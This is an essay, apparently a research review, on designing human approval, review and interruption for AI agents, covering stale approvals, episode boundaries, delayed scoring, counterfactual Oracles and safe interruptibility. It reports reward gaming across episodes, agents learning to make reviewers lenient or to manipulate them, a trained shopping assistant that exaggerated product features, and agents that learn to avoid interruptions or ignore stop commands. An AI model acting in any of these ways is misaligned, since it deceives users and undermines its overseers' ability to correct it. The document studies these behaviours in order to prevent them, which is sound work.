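Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals go out of date in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a self-repairing online marketplace. They took actions that an automatic checker had found acceptable and tested them against the system's state eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system. The checker applied a fixed rule, so the figures separate the effect of time from errors of human judgement.

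Faster approval would help some of these systems more than others. In the marketplace, the checker's verdict on a proposed action had changed after one step in 16.5% of cases and after eight steps in 32.7%. In the sensor network, the share was already near 48% after one step and hardly rose after that, so a reviewer would gain little by answering in two steps instead of eight. These shares cover changes in both directions, since a rejected action can become reasonable later, while nobody looks at it again.

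### Approvals with an expiry date

The simplest remedy is to let an approval lapse after a fixed time. But a short limit throws away approvals that are still good, and a long one lets bad ones through. Shraga and colleagues tested a limit that adapts to the situation, based on roughly this estimate:

time left ≈ distance to the limit ÷ recent rate of change

At 24 °C, with the hall warming by 0.2 °C a minute, an approval would last 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 minutes. At 27 °C, it would last 15. In the five simulators, this method cut the share of approvals that expired before use to between 0% and 1.8%. The researchers examined the effect on reward only in the sensor network, where the adaptive limit left the average reward at −960, the same as with no limit, while a fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200. The estimate relies on recent changes, so a sudden event, such as a fan failure, can make an approval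 expire much sooner than predicted.

An expiry date on the approval differs from a time limit on the request, which sets how long the agent waits for an answer. Temporal's sample agent ends its task if nobody answers within five minutes, a limit developers can change. This stops a late approval from taking effect, but if the reviewer needs 30 minutes, it would block every approval, including those that still fit the situation. Either kind of limit needs a fallback for when time runs out, and Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not automatically safe.

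### Conditions and a fresh check

Another remedy ties the approval to the facts behind it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that someone approves for payment before the company blocks the vendor. The approval covers one payment under one recorded state of the task, so blocking the vendor changes that state and voids the approval. The approval also works only once, so a retry cannot pay the invoice twice. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane and Yerramsetti, 2026) tested a similar system on 42 scripted cases. Later events invalidated 15 of the approvals. The system stopped 14 of those 15 actions in time and had to compensate for the other, which had already taken effect. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so 15 in 42 is not an estimate of how often approvals become invalid in practice.

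The difficult part is deciding which changes should cancel an approval. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several checks for agents that change records in a database. One check blocked the action if anything in the system had changed. A second blocked it if the relevant record had changed. A third blocked it only if a stated condition no longer held, such as a data file having passed its validation test. All three stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. When the changes were harmless, the first check blocked 100% of actions, the second 80% and the third none.

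When the researchers added five hazards that the third check's list of conditions did not mention, including an expired approval, the check missed all five. The second check caught the three that altered the record. All three checks missed the other two, which altered information stored elsewhere. A list of conditions therefore works best for routine actions whose dangers people already know, and a cruder check may be worth its false alarms when the dangers are unclear.

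If the software checked the conditions and then made the change as a separate step, an event could occur between the two and make the action unsafe. When the researchers forced an event into that gap, 45.5% of all actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. When events arrived at random, at most 0.2% were unsafe, because the gap was so short. The reliable versions combined the check and the change into one operation, and some of them locked the record so that other users had to wait. Locking pauses a small part of the world for only about half a millisecond, but few organisations could lock a shared record for a 30-minute review.

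The software also has to track which state the approval was for. In one test, the agent reported which version of the record it had seen. Some models often reported the wrong version, and 4.9% of actions were unsafe as a result. When the software recorded the version instead, no actions were unsafe. It also makes sense for the system to store what a human reviewer saw rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

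Zheng and colleagues tested how small language models respond to a failed check. When told only that the record had changed, the models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. When told which condition had failed and its current value, they did so in 1.6%. Sending the request back to the reviewer is safer, but a full second review takes as long as the first. In the server hall, the temperature would rise from 30 °C to 36 °C during that review if the old setting stayed in place.

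Fritz and McIlraith describe a way out of this loop. Planning might take 10 seconds, and adjusting the plan to what changed in that time might take 8. Less will change during those 8 seconds, so the next adjustment might take only 6. Eventually the planner catches up with the changes, whereas one that starts from scratch each time may never do so. For a reviewer, this means that the second request should show only what has changed since the first, such as "The hall is now at 30 °C, not 24 °C", which takes only a moment to read.

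Checking whether an action's preconditions still hold takes resources. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) weighs those resources against the value of the information each check provides. That value depends on how much harm the action would do if its precondition had failed, and on how good the best alternative is. A condition that barely affects the outcome may not be worth monitoring.

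### Approving a range or a plan

A reviewer can also approve more than one action at a time. In the server hall, the reviewer might allow any setting that keeps the temperature between 20 and 26 °C and require full cooling above 27 °C. The controller would then rarely have to wait for approval. But the reviewer has to judge situations that have not happened yet, and an approval that covers more situations can go wrong in more ways.

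In OpenAI's toolkit, a person can approve a tool for the rest of a run, and the approval still applies if the developer saves the run and resumes it later. Someone who allows an agent to send emails on Monday may therefore have allowed the emails it sends when it resumes on Thursday, whatever they contain.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. A person who has to approve every step, however, may miss the one that matters among hundreds of requests. A reasonable compromise is to approve a plan that limits the most dangerous steps. For example, the reviewer might approve a database migration as a whole but require a separate approval before the agent deletes the old copy.

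### Code review

Programmers have long dealt with approvals that go out of date. A developer copies the shared version of a program, called the main branch, and changes the copy. A colleague reads the change and approves it. Meanwhile, other developers add their own changes to the main branch, so the approved change may no longer work when the developer adds it.

Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues measured the problem at Uber in *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (2019). Changes had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main branch if they were based on a version of it that was one to ten hours old. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two simultaneous changes to the same part of the code, and 40% with 16. Before one release of the passenger app, developers added hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower, and engineers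 spent hours finding which ones caused it.

The remedies resemble those for agents. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option that records exactly which changes the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if they later differ. A separate setting for automatic tests can be "strict" or "loose". The strict setting requires a developer to bring the copy up to date with the main branch before merging, which means more test runs. The loose setting lets the developer skip this update, so incompatible changes may come to light only after the merge. The update required by the strict setting may also alter the approved changes and cancel the approval.

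A queue avoids some of this work by testing each change against the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it. Testing changes strictly one at a time soon becomes too slow. With 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days. Uber's system predicts which changes will pass, tests the most likely combinations in parallel, and lets unrelated changes through independently. By the time of *CI at Scale* (2025), it handled tens of thousands of changes a month from more than four thousand engineers.

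This works because the slow step, a person reading the change, happens only once, while a machine repeats the tests at the last moment. The tests can show that the program still runs, but not that the change is still a good idea. Agents that act on databases or accounts could use the same division of labour wherever someone can write down what a safe result looks like. It is harder to apply to a conversation or a busy street.

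### The case for pausing

Despite its drawbacks, approval before action can prevent harm that later correction could only repair. In Human Intervention RL, the agent that was penalized afterwards kept causing catastrophes in Pong, while the agent whose actions could be blocked caused none. The advantage is greatest when nobody can undo the action. Zhu and Cai note that a physical system has no general equivalent of restoring a saved copy, and that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action has notified the person without giving them control.

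Many tasks can also wait. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers of agents in real or pilot use during 2025. Among the 53 who answered a question about delay, 66% allowed response times of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had agents that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. Only five needed answers in real time, including teams whose voice agents had to keep up with a conversation.

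These figures are only indirect evidence for pausing, because they describe how long people will wait for an agent's response, not how long reviewers take or how much changes in the meantime. One team's agent prepared insurance requests for doctors, and the facts in a patient's file probably change little in an hour. Another team's agent helped engineers sort out incidents in running software. The engineers might accept waiting several minutes for an answer, but the incident would continue while they waited.

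Developers can sometimes move the pause to a point where it is less disruptive. A coding agent can work in an isolated copy of a project and hand over a finished change for review, as Zhu and Cai describe. Nobody else depends on that copy, so the change can wait overnight. Only the final merge affects the live system, and automatic tests can check the change against the current main branch just before the merge.

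## Review after an episode when the world is not reset

A reviewer who cannot check every action in time can judge a whole episode once it is over, so the agent never has to wait for approval. But the reviewer's score is misleading if the episode changes the conditions in which the next one starts.

Christiano's assumption that the learner maximises each episode's reward independently comes with a precise standard of success. Under Arbital's definition, a learner is competitive with a fixed policy X if, for every sequence of episodes, its total reward is almost as large as the total X would have earned in those episodes. The shortfall is the learner's *regret*. This definition takes the sequence of episodes as given, but if nobody resets the world, the learner's behaviour helps determine which episodes it faces.

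### The last 20 minutes of a shift

Suppose each shift in the server hall is one episode. The hall is at 24 °C near the end of a shift, and it warms by 0.2 °C a minute when the cooling is off. A controller that turns the cooling off for the last 20 minutes saves 4 units of cost but leaves the hall at 28 °C. The next shift then incurs 10 units of cost from extra cooling and heat penalties.

In a simulator that returns to 24 °C after every shift, the trick gains 4 units per shift, or 40 over ten shifts. In a real hall, where the temperature is not reset, it gains 4 units in the first shift but loses 6 in each later one, for a total loss of 50 over ten shifts. That total excludes the loss that the tenth shift causes in the eleventh.

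The table compares this controller with a careful one that never uses the trick. Scores are per shift after the pattern has settled, and a score of 0 represents a normal shift that starts at 24 °C.

| Comparison | With the trick | Careful controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shift starts at 24 °C after a reset | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| No resets, both controllers judged on the hot shifts that the trick creates | −6 | −10 | +4 |
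| No resets, each controller runs its own series of shifts | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Christiano's definition uses the comparison in the middle row, so it assigns the controller zero regret even though the hall loses 6 units a shift because of it. A reviewer who compares shifts that started equally hot makes the same mistake. The scores have fallen since the trick began, but each shift's record shows only that the hall was already hot when the shift started.

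### Episodes that end and episodes that are cut off

A game of chess ends because there is nothing left to play. A shift ends because of the clock, and the hall carries on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning algorithms often confuse the two. Many algorithms learn the value of a state from a target y, which combines the reward r just received with an estimate v̂ of the reward still to come from the next state s′:

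y = r, if the task itself has ended

y = r + γ·v̂(s′), otherwise, including when time has run out

A common mistake is to use the first line when time runs out, which treats the time limit as if nothing happens afterwards. Pardo and colleagues illustrate the result with a small problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which earns 1 point at once and loses 1 point at every later step. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to jump at the last step. When the input to their simulated one-legged robot included the time remaining, the robot similarly learned to throw itself forward just before the limit and fall over, because the fall came too late to reduce its reward.

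The second line removes the reason for this. With that correction, a simulated robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found the same benefit with other simulated robots and noted that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

In the server hall, the correction lowers the trick's score to account for the heat it leaves behind. If v̂ is 10 units lower at 28 °C than at 24 °C, the trick scores 4 − 10 = −6 (ignoring the discount). But the controller has to learn that 10-unit difference from shifts that start hot. If its trainers restore the hall to 24 °C before every shift, it never trains on a hot start, and its estimate of v̂ at 28 °C is a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for this reason.

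The correction also has a safety drawback. It gives the learner an incentive to affect what happens after the episode, which is desirable for temperature. But v̂ covers all future reward, including the scores reviewers give later, so the learner can also gain by influencing those reviewers. Treating each episode independently was meant to prevent this.

### Learning with few resets

Learning itself is harder without resets. Standard experiments reset the simulator every 100 to 1,000 steps, which *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) equates to a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. The paper's benchmark, EARL, has six simulated robot tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives final performance on three of the tasks, where 1 is the maximum.

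| Training | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, standard algorithm | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, with a second policy that undoes the task | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, with a curriculum of practice goals | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

A robot learning to close a door has to reopen it to practise again. The standard algorithm was not trained to do this, because it earned reward for as long as the door stayed shut. It therefore collected about as much reward during training (0.37 per step) as the method that learned to reopen the door (0.33), but its final policy failed when tested from an open door. A reviewer who looked only at the reward collected during training would have missed this difference.

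Resets can also hide weaknesses. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. The policy trained with an undo phase lost 14.3%, and the one trained with a curriculum lost 2%. Agents trained without frequent resets had encountered more situations and learned to handle them.

An undo phase makes the agent responsible for resetting the world. In the server hall, a rule that every shift must end at 24 °C would do the same, and reviewers could then compare shifts fairly with respect to temperature. The rule would not restore a worn pump, though, and no agent can undo everything. A robot arm, for example, can push an object out of its own reach. EARL lets an agent ask for help in such cases and keeps its occasional resets. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out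 that this leaves open how learning would proceed without any resets.

### Incentives that cross episodes

Even if reviewers score every episode separately, an agent may learn to exploit the links between episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* when the learner does not pick up a behaviour that would improve its performance. A small change to the training method can lead the learner to pick up that behaviour.

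The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. They set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should have ignored the next step and defected. Simple learners almost always defected. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Learners that had cooperated earlier were now getting the extra point, so they were more likely to be copied, even though no single learner was planning ahead.

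Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed even without this selection step. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now usually cooperated on its previous move too, so the algorithm credited the current move with points the previous one had earned.

Selection across episodes favours any behaviour that improves later results, not only cooperation that sounds good, such as leaving the next shift a cool server hall. In a simulated news site, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training improved predictions of what users would click, but also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The same process could favour an agent that gradually makes its reviewers more lenient.

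One proposed remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one inherits the results of another's behaviour. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most of the simple tests, but it did not work well in the news simulation. It would also be a mistake in the server hall, because a controller that moves to a different hall after every shift never has to deal with the heat it left behind.

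Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term *incentivized episode* for the period over which training actively pushes a model to improve its results. This period may differ from what people would naturally call an episode. If a company scores its controllers every shift but keeps the ones with the best weekly totals, the incentivized episode is at least a week.

It is less clear how often ordinary training optimises across episode boundaries. Commenters discussed this under Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. One imagined an algorithm that completely scrambles a model after each failure and leaves it alone after each success. The models that last are those whose behaviour also leads to success in later episodes, even though the algorithm checks only the current one. Another replied that most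 algorithms in use roughly converge to maximising reward within each episode. A third worried that a model could still learn to care about later episodes, especially in the real world, where the boundaries are blurred. All three could be right, because the first two claims concern what training selects for and the third concerns the goals the model ends up with.

### When to score

The reviewer also has to decide when to give a score. A reviewer who scores at the end of the shift sees 4 units saved and a hall at 28 °C, and must estimate what the heat will cost. The estimate can be rough, because the true cost is 10 units and any charge above 4 makes the trick unprofitable. But a reviewer who checks only the electricity bill will reward the trick. A reviewer who waits until the end of the next shift sees the full cost, mixed with the effects of that shift's own settings, the weather and perhaps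 a broken fan.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly early scores can go wrong when the agent can influence the prediction. The researchers trained two shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that stood in for human customers. The model rated one assistant straight after the conversation and the other after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

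| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first assistant had learned to make products sound better than they were. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the assistant had said about the product, so exaggerating no longer helped. Simulating the outcome also gave the reviewer some of the benefit of a late score without the wait. However, it is easy to simulate whether a television has a certain feature, and Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of events to need more elaborate methods.

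In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, on Arbital, Christiano considers evaluations that wait for real-world results. If an AI designs a building, people can build it, see whether it stands and serves its purpose, and only then score the design. His basic procedure withholds an answer until the reviewer has finished judging it, which would prevent anyone from constructing the building. He therefore allows the reviewer to have a plan carried out before the evaluation is complete, which means the reviewer judges the plan in a world it is already changing.

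The longer the review is delayed, the more likely it is that a highly rated plan got its rating by compromising the reviewer's judgement, for example by having the reviewer replaced with someone more agreeable. As a precaution, Christiano proposes judging the plan's safety early and its effectiveness later. One AI makes the plan, and another helps the reviewer check that the plan is unlikely to interfere with the later evaluation.

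This division makes sense if the early question is easier than the late one. It often will be, because whether a plan gives the agent influence over its reviewers is a narrower question than whether the plan will succeed. But the answer is still a prediction, and it can go out of date. A plan that had no effect on the reviewers in March may affect them in June, after a reorganisation puts them under the manager whose budget the plan improved. The safety check therefore needs repeating while the plan runs. The second AI also has to notice what the first one missed or concealed, which is less likely if both learned from the same data.

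Christiano adds a deterrent. An honest agent should receive nearly the maximum score, and one caught manipulating should receive a very low one. With scores from −1 to 1, suppose that successful manipulation earns 1 and detected manipulation earns −1. If q is the chance of success, manipulation has an expected score of

q·1 + (1 − q)·(−1) = 2q − 1

If honesty scores 0.9, manipulation does better on average only when q is above 95%. But honest long-term plans often fail through bad luck, and if honesty scores only 0.2 on average, manipulation does better when q is above 60%. Christiano suggests comparing each plan with the best available alternative instead of an ideal result, so that a sound plan in a difficult situation still scores well.

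Training an agent by trial and error is not realistic when the results of its decisions take very long to appear, such as 40 years. Christiano sees no real alternative to scoring actions by what the reviewer expects to happen in the long run and how good that would be. The reviewer can still carry out the action and watch its short-term results before scoring it. The main drawback is that the reviewer's long-term judgement then limits the agent's.

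David Lindner described MONA, a recent version of this idea, on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). The agent trains only on immediate rewards, but these include a person's opinion of where each step is likely to lead. It can therefore learn good long-term plans as long as people understand them, and it gains nothing from a plan whose benefits they can't foresee. In the server hall, the 10-unit charge would come from the reviewer instead of the controller's own estimate v̂. The controller would stop leaving the hall hot without gaining a reason to influence next week's reviewer.

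### Answers that nobody may read yet

One safety proposal goes further and prevents an agent's output from affecting the world until its episode is over. It concerns *Oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. An Oracle's answer can still change what it predicts. If investors believe its forecast of a company's profit, their belief may help make the forecast come true. A capable Oracle could use the same influence to manipulate its readers.

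Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual Oracle. Occasionally and at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the Oracle's answer, F is the true value, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². I_E is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people were allowed to read it. An Oracle whose answer people will read has already received its reward of zero and shut down, so it cannot gain anything by influencing them.

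The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its normal value plus 60% of the forecast. If the normal profit was 6 and the Oracle forecast 6, the company made 7.8. A forecaster that learned from published forecasts would match the actual profit only if it forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle learned to answer 6, the profit the company would have made if nobody had seen the forecast. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

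Wei Dai's post generalises the rule to say that during any episode used for training, the answer should stay in a protected system until the software has computed the score. Companies can go on trading in the meantime, but nobody may use the answer. A forecast of profits in three months would therefore stay hidden for three months. A system that forecasts the temperature of the server hall every half-hour produces 48 forecasts a day. If it hides 1% of them, about one forecast every two days goes unread, and that forecast might have warned of overheating. The automatic full-cooling rule could still protect the hall, and the Oracle would then learn to predict what happens with that rule in place.

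The pause is also easy to break by accident. If the operator hides one Oracle's answer and puts the same question to a second Oracle, the first may learn to predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Wei Dai's commenters raised the same problem for separate organisations that each run an Oracle. Questions such as whether a medical treatment works are harder still, because people have to try the treatment to find out, even when they haven't seen the Oracle's answer.

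*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids the real wait by hiding answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the design depends on how well the system models a world where nobody reads them.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a locked door to enforce the pause. The AI is in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero. Nothing the AI causes outside the room can affect its rewards for that episode, so it has no reason to seek power outside.

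The outside world does not stop, so the AI also has to learn that outside events are irrelevant to its rewards. The computer stores those rewards, and an AI might consider whether it could persuade the operator to have them changed after leaving. Cohen and colleagues therefore favour models of the world that treat everything outside as "frozen" during an episode. They prove that, if harmful models need more memory, the AI will probably settle on a harmless one eventually.

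The sealed room also rules out late scoring, so the operator has to judge a proposed cancer treatment, for example, without seeing whether it works. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI will therefore aim to be convincing. They consider this tolerable because people can test its proposals between episodes and return better informed. The design suits a system whose only output is text, but it cannot work for a controller whose settings change the temperature of the server hall long before anyone scores the shift.

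## What an agent learns from being paused

An agent in training learns from everything that happens to it, including its pauses. If a reviewer often pauses it in one kind of situation, the agent earns less reward there and may start to avoid such situations, even though the task hasn't changed.

### The robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains on half of its trips outside, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward for those trips. If each trip counts as one step, going out yields 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

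Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption part of the agent's behaviour instead of part of its environment. When someone presses the button, software temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with an interruption policy π_INT, which might drive the robot back indoors. The agent's actual behaviour is then a mixture:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

The function I(s) is 1 if state s calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the agent then obeys. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy π still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, describes the goal as building agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

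If θ were fixed at 1 and reviewers always took over when the server hall reached 27 °C, the controller would never learn how its own settings work above that temperature. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start lower and rise towards 1. One of their schedules is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and one decision a minute, the controller would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million minutes, or nearly two years. A smaller c lowers that share but also slows exploration. Ignoring stop commands makes the controller less safe, although the schedule allows for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt it at every step.

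### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA fails

Both algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), using the best action a′ in the next state

SARSA: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), using the action a′ that the agent actually took there

An interruption that forces a bad action in the next state lowers SARSA's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a small example in which γ is 0.5. A cautious action earns 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. A better action earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but leads to a state where an interruption can force the agent to take an action that earns 0. If the agent obeys at least half the time, the better action is worth less than 1.75. SARSA learns this lower value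 and permanently chooses the cautious action, while Q-learning learns the value of 2 and keeps choosing the better one.

A small change to SARSA fixes this problem. When the algorithm updates its table, it draws the next action a′ from the agent's own policy π instead of using the action the interruption imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that both this version and ordinary Q-learning are safely interruptible.

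### What the proof leaves out

The proof for these two algorithms assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so it does not cover irreversible damage. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and it describes only what the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but they offer the result as a counterexample to the view that a very intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

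*Safely Interruptible Agents* leaves open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and gives policy search as an example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, with SARSA as algorithms that are not safely interruptible as they stand but can sometimes be fixed with a simple modification. The question matters because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods.

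Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. Suppose the server-hall controller is rewarded too much for saving electricity, and a reviewer keeps stopping it from letting the hall overheat. A safely interruptible controller is designed not to learn from these interruptions, so it proposes the same setting the next day. The reviewer's objection has to change the reward in some other way. Human Intervention RL instead penalizes the agent for every action that a person blocks.

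An agent also shouldn't ignore interruptions that it needs to plan for. The server-hall controller has to request a review early enough for the answer to arrive before the hall overheats. If it plans as if nobody will pause it, it has no reason to ask early. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar problem with scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist the shutdown, but it should leave its work in good order beforehand. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

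Safe interruptibility can be tricky to test. rmoehn, a user of the forum LessWrong, tested Q-learning and a version of SARSA by counting the time steps that agents spent in different regions, with and without interruptions. Armstrong pointed out that this count can make an agent look biased even when interruptions haven't affected what it learns, because they still change where it goes. A fairer test is to switch the interruptions off and then observe what the agent does.

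### Several agents learning at once

Agents that share an environment can also learn from one another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close, so Bob's car learns that following closely keeps both cars moving fast. The reward for speed is larger than the small penalty for tailgating. Adam can still take over, but Bob's car now stays so close that he is afraid to brake even if there is snow on the road.

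Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm does not solve this, because each car's best behaviour depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a different standard, under which interruptions must not change how each agent updates its values after a given state and action. Q-learning meets this standard if every agent sees what all the others did, but not if each sees only its own actions. In their example, two agents each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. If an operator often forces the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a reward, and it cannot tell that the interruptions are the reason.

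The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted, so that all of them can leave that step out of their training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works for agents that store their value estimates in tables. They leave neural networks for later work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions create.

### How waiting enters the reward

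Orseau and Armstrong's agents do not choose when to be interrupted. If an agent can ask for a review, how often it asks depends on how much reward it loses by waiting. Suppose the server-hall controller can request its 30-minute review at any time.

If the trainers discount rewards by the number of decisions, the whole review might count as one step or none. The controller then loses almost nothing by waiting, so it gains from asking whenever the answer might help even slightly, and it has no incentive to limit how much of the reviewer's time it uses.

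If the trainers use a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per minute, a 30-minute review multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.99^30 ≈ 0.74. An agent that earns nothing while it waits should therefore ask for a review only if the answer will raise that later value by at least about 35%, since 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35. For a two-hour review, the answer would have to more than triple it. With γ = 0.999, a 30-minute review needs an improvement of only about 3%. The trainers may have chosen γ for other reasons, but it also determines how much a reviewer's answer must improve later value to justify the wait.

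This reasoning assumes that rewards are positive. The server hall's rewards are penalties, and discounting shrinks those too. If the controller expects a future worth −100 and no penalties accrue during the wait, a review raises that to −74 even if the reviewer adds nothing useful. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes the same reversal for shutdown. If being switched off gives a return of 0, an agent does better by staying on when it expects a positive return and by being switched off when it expects a negative one.

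The trainers could stop both discounting and rewards during a review. This removes the pressure to avoid review, but it once more leaves the controller with no penalty for asking. It also misrepresents the environment, because the hall keeps using electricity. If the controller would lose 5 units of reward over the next half-hour whatever it did, asking for a review would keep that loss out of its recorded total. The trainers can correct this by counting the rewards that accumulate during the wait. The controller is then penalized for letting the hall warm up, as it should be, but still not for using the reviewer's time.

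A designer can subtract a fixed amount of reward for each review to account for the reviewer's time. Travnik and colleagues used a similar penalty in their robot-arm experiments. Once the signal changed to "emergency", the agent lost reward in proportion to the time that passed before it stopped the arm. Neither penalty grows with the value of later rewards, whereas under discounting the same wait loses ten times as much value when the later rewards are ten times as large. The weakness of any such penalty is that the agent weighs it against its own estimate of what a review would be worth. If the penalty is 2 units, the agent asks for a review only when it expects to gain more than 2. That estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a review would be most useful.

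Orseau and Armstrong mention an earlier proposal by Armstrong to compensate an agent for the reward it loses when interrupted. The compensation has to be accurate, because too little gives the agent a reason to avoid interruptions and too much gives it a reason to seek them. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning when someone presses the button is not enough, because an agent whose trial ends there still collects less reward in total. It proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it appears to carry on working and collecting reward. This replaces the lost reward, but the agent also learns any errors in the simulation.

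Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter run, and nobody would have to calculate the right compensation. But the proposal is about shutdown, and a review can do more than change the length of a run. If the hall warms during a review in one of two equally long shifts, the agent may still prefer one shift to the other.

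### Deleting the interrupted stretches

Deleting every interrupted episode from the training data creates a bias of its own. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a LessWrong post, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, a and b. Without the discount, action b is worth 1/2, while action a is worth only 1/3 on average because it sometimes leads to a reward of 2/3 and sometimes to a worse state. If a person interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the worse state, and the trainers delete those episodes, action a always earns 2/3 in the remaining data. The agent then switches to a and causes more interruptions than before.

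The same could happen in the server hall if reviewers step in mainly when it is about to overheat. Deleting the shifts when they intervened would leave a record in which weak cooling never caused trouble.

El Mhamdi and colleagues can delete interrupted steps without this bias because, in their model, the decision to interrupt a step does not depend on how that step turns out, and because they keep the steps that led up to it. Real reviewers respond to what has already happened. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analyses data on when people step in to correct an agent, models the decision to step in as depending on the agent's progress over time as well as its current state. Someone who steps in after ten minutes of poor progress is reacting to those ten minutes. Trainers can safely drop the steps in which the person was in control, but if they also drop the ten minutes before, they remove mostly bad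 results.

### When the agent cannot see its reward

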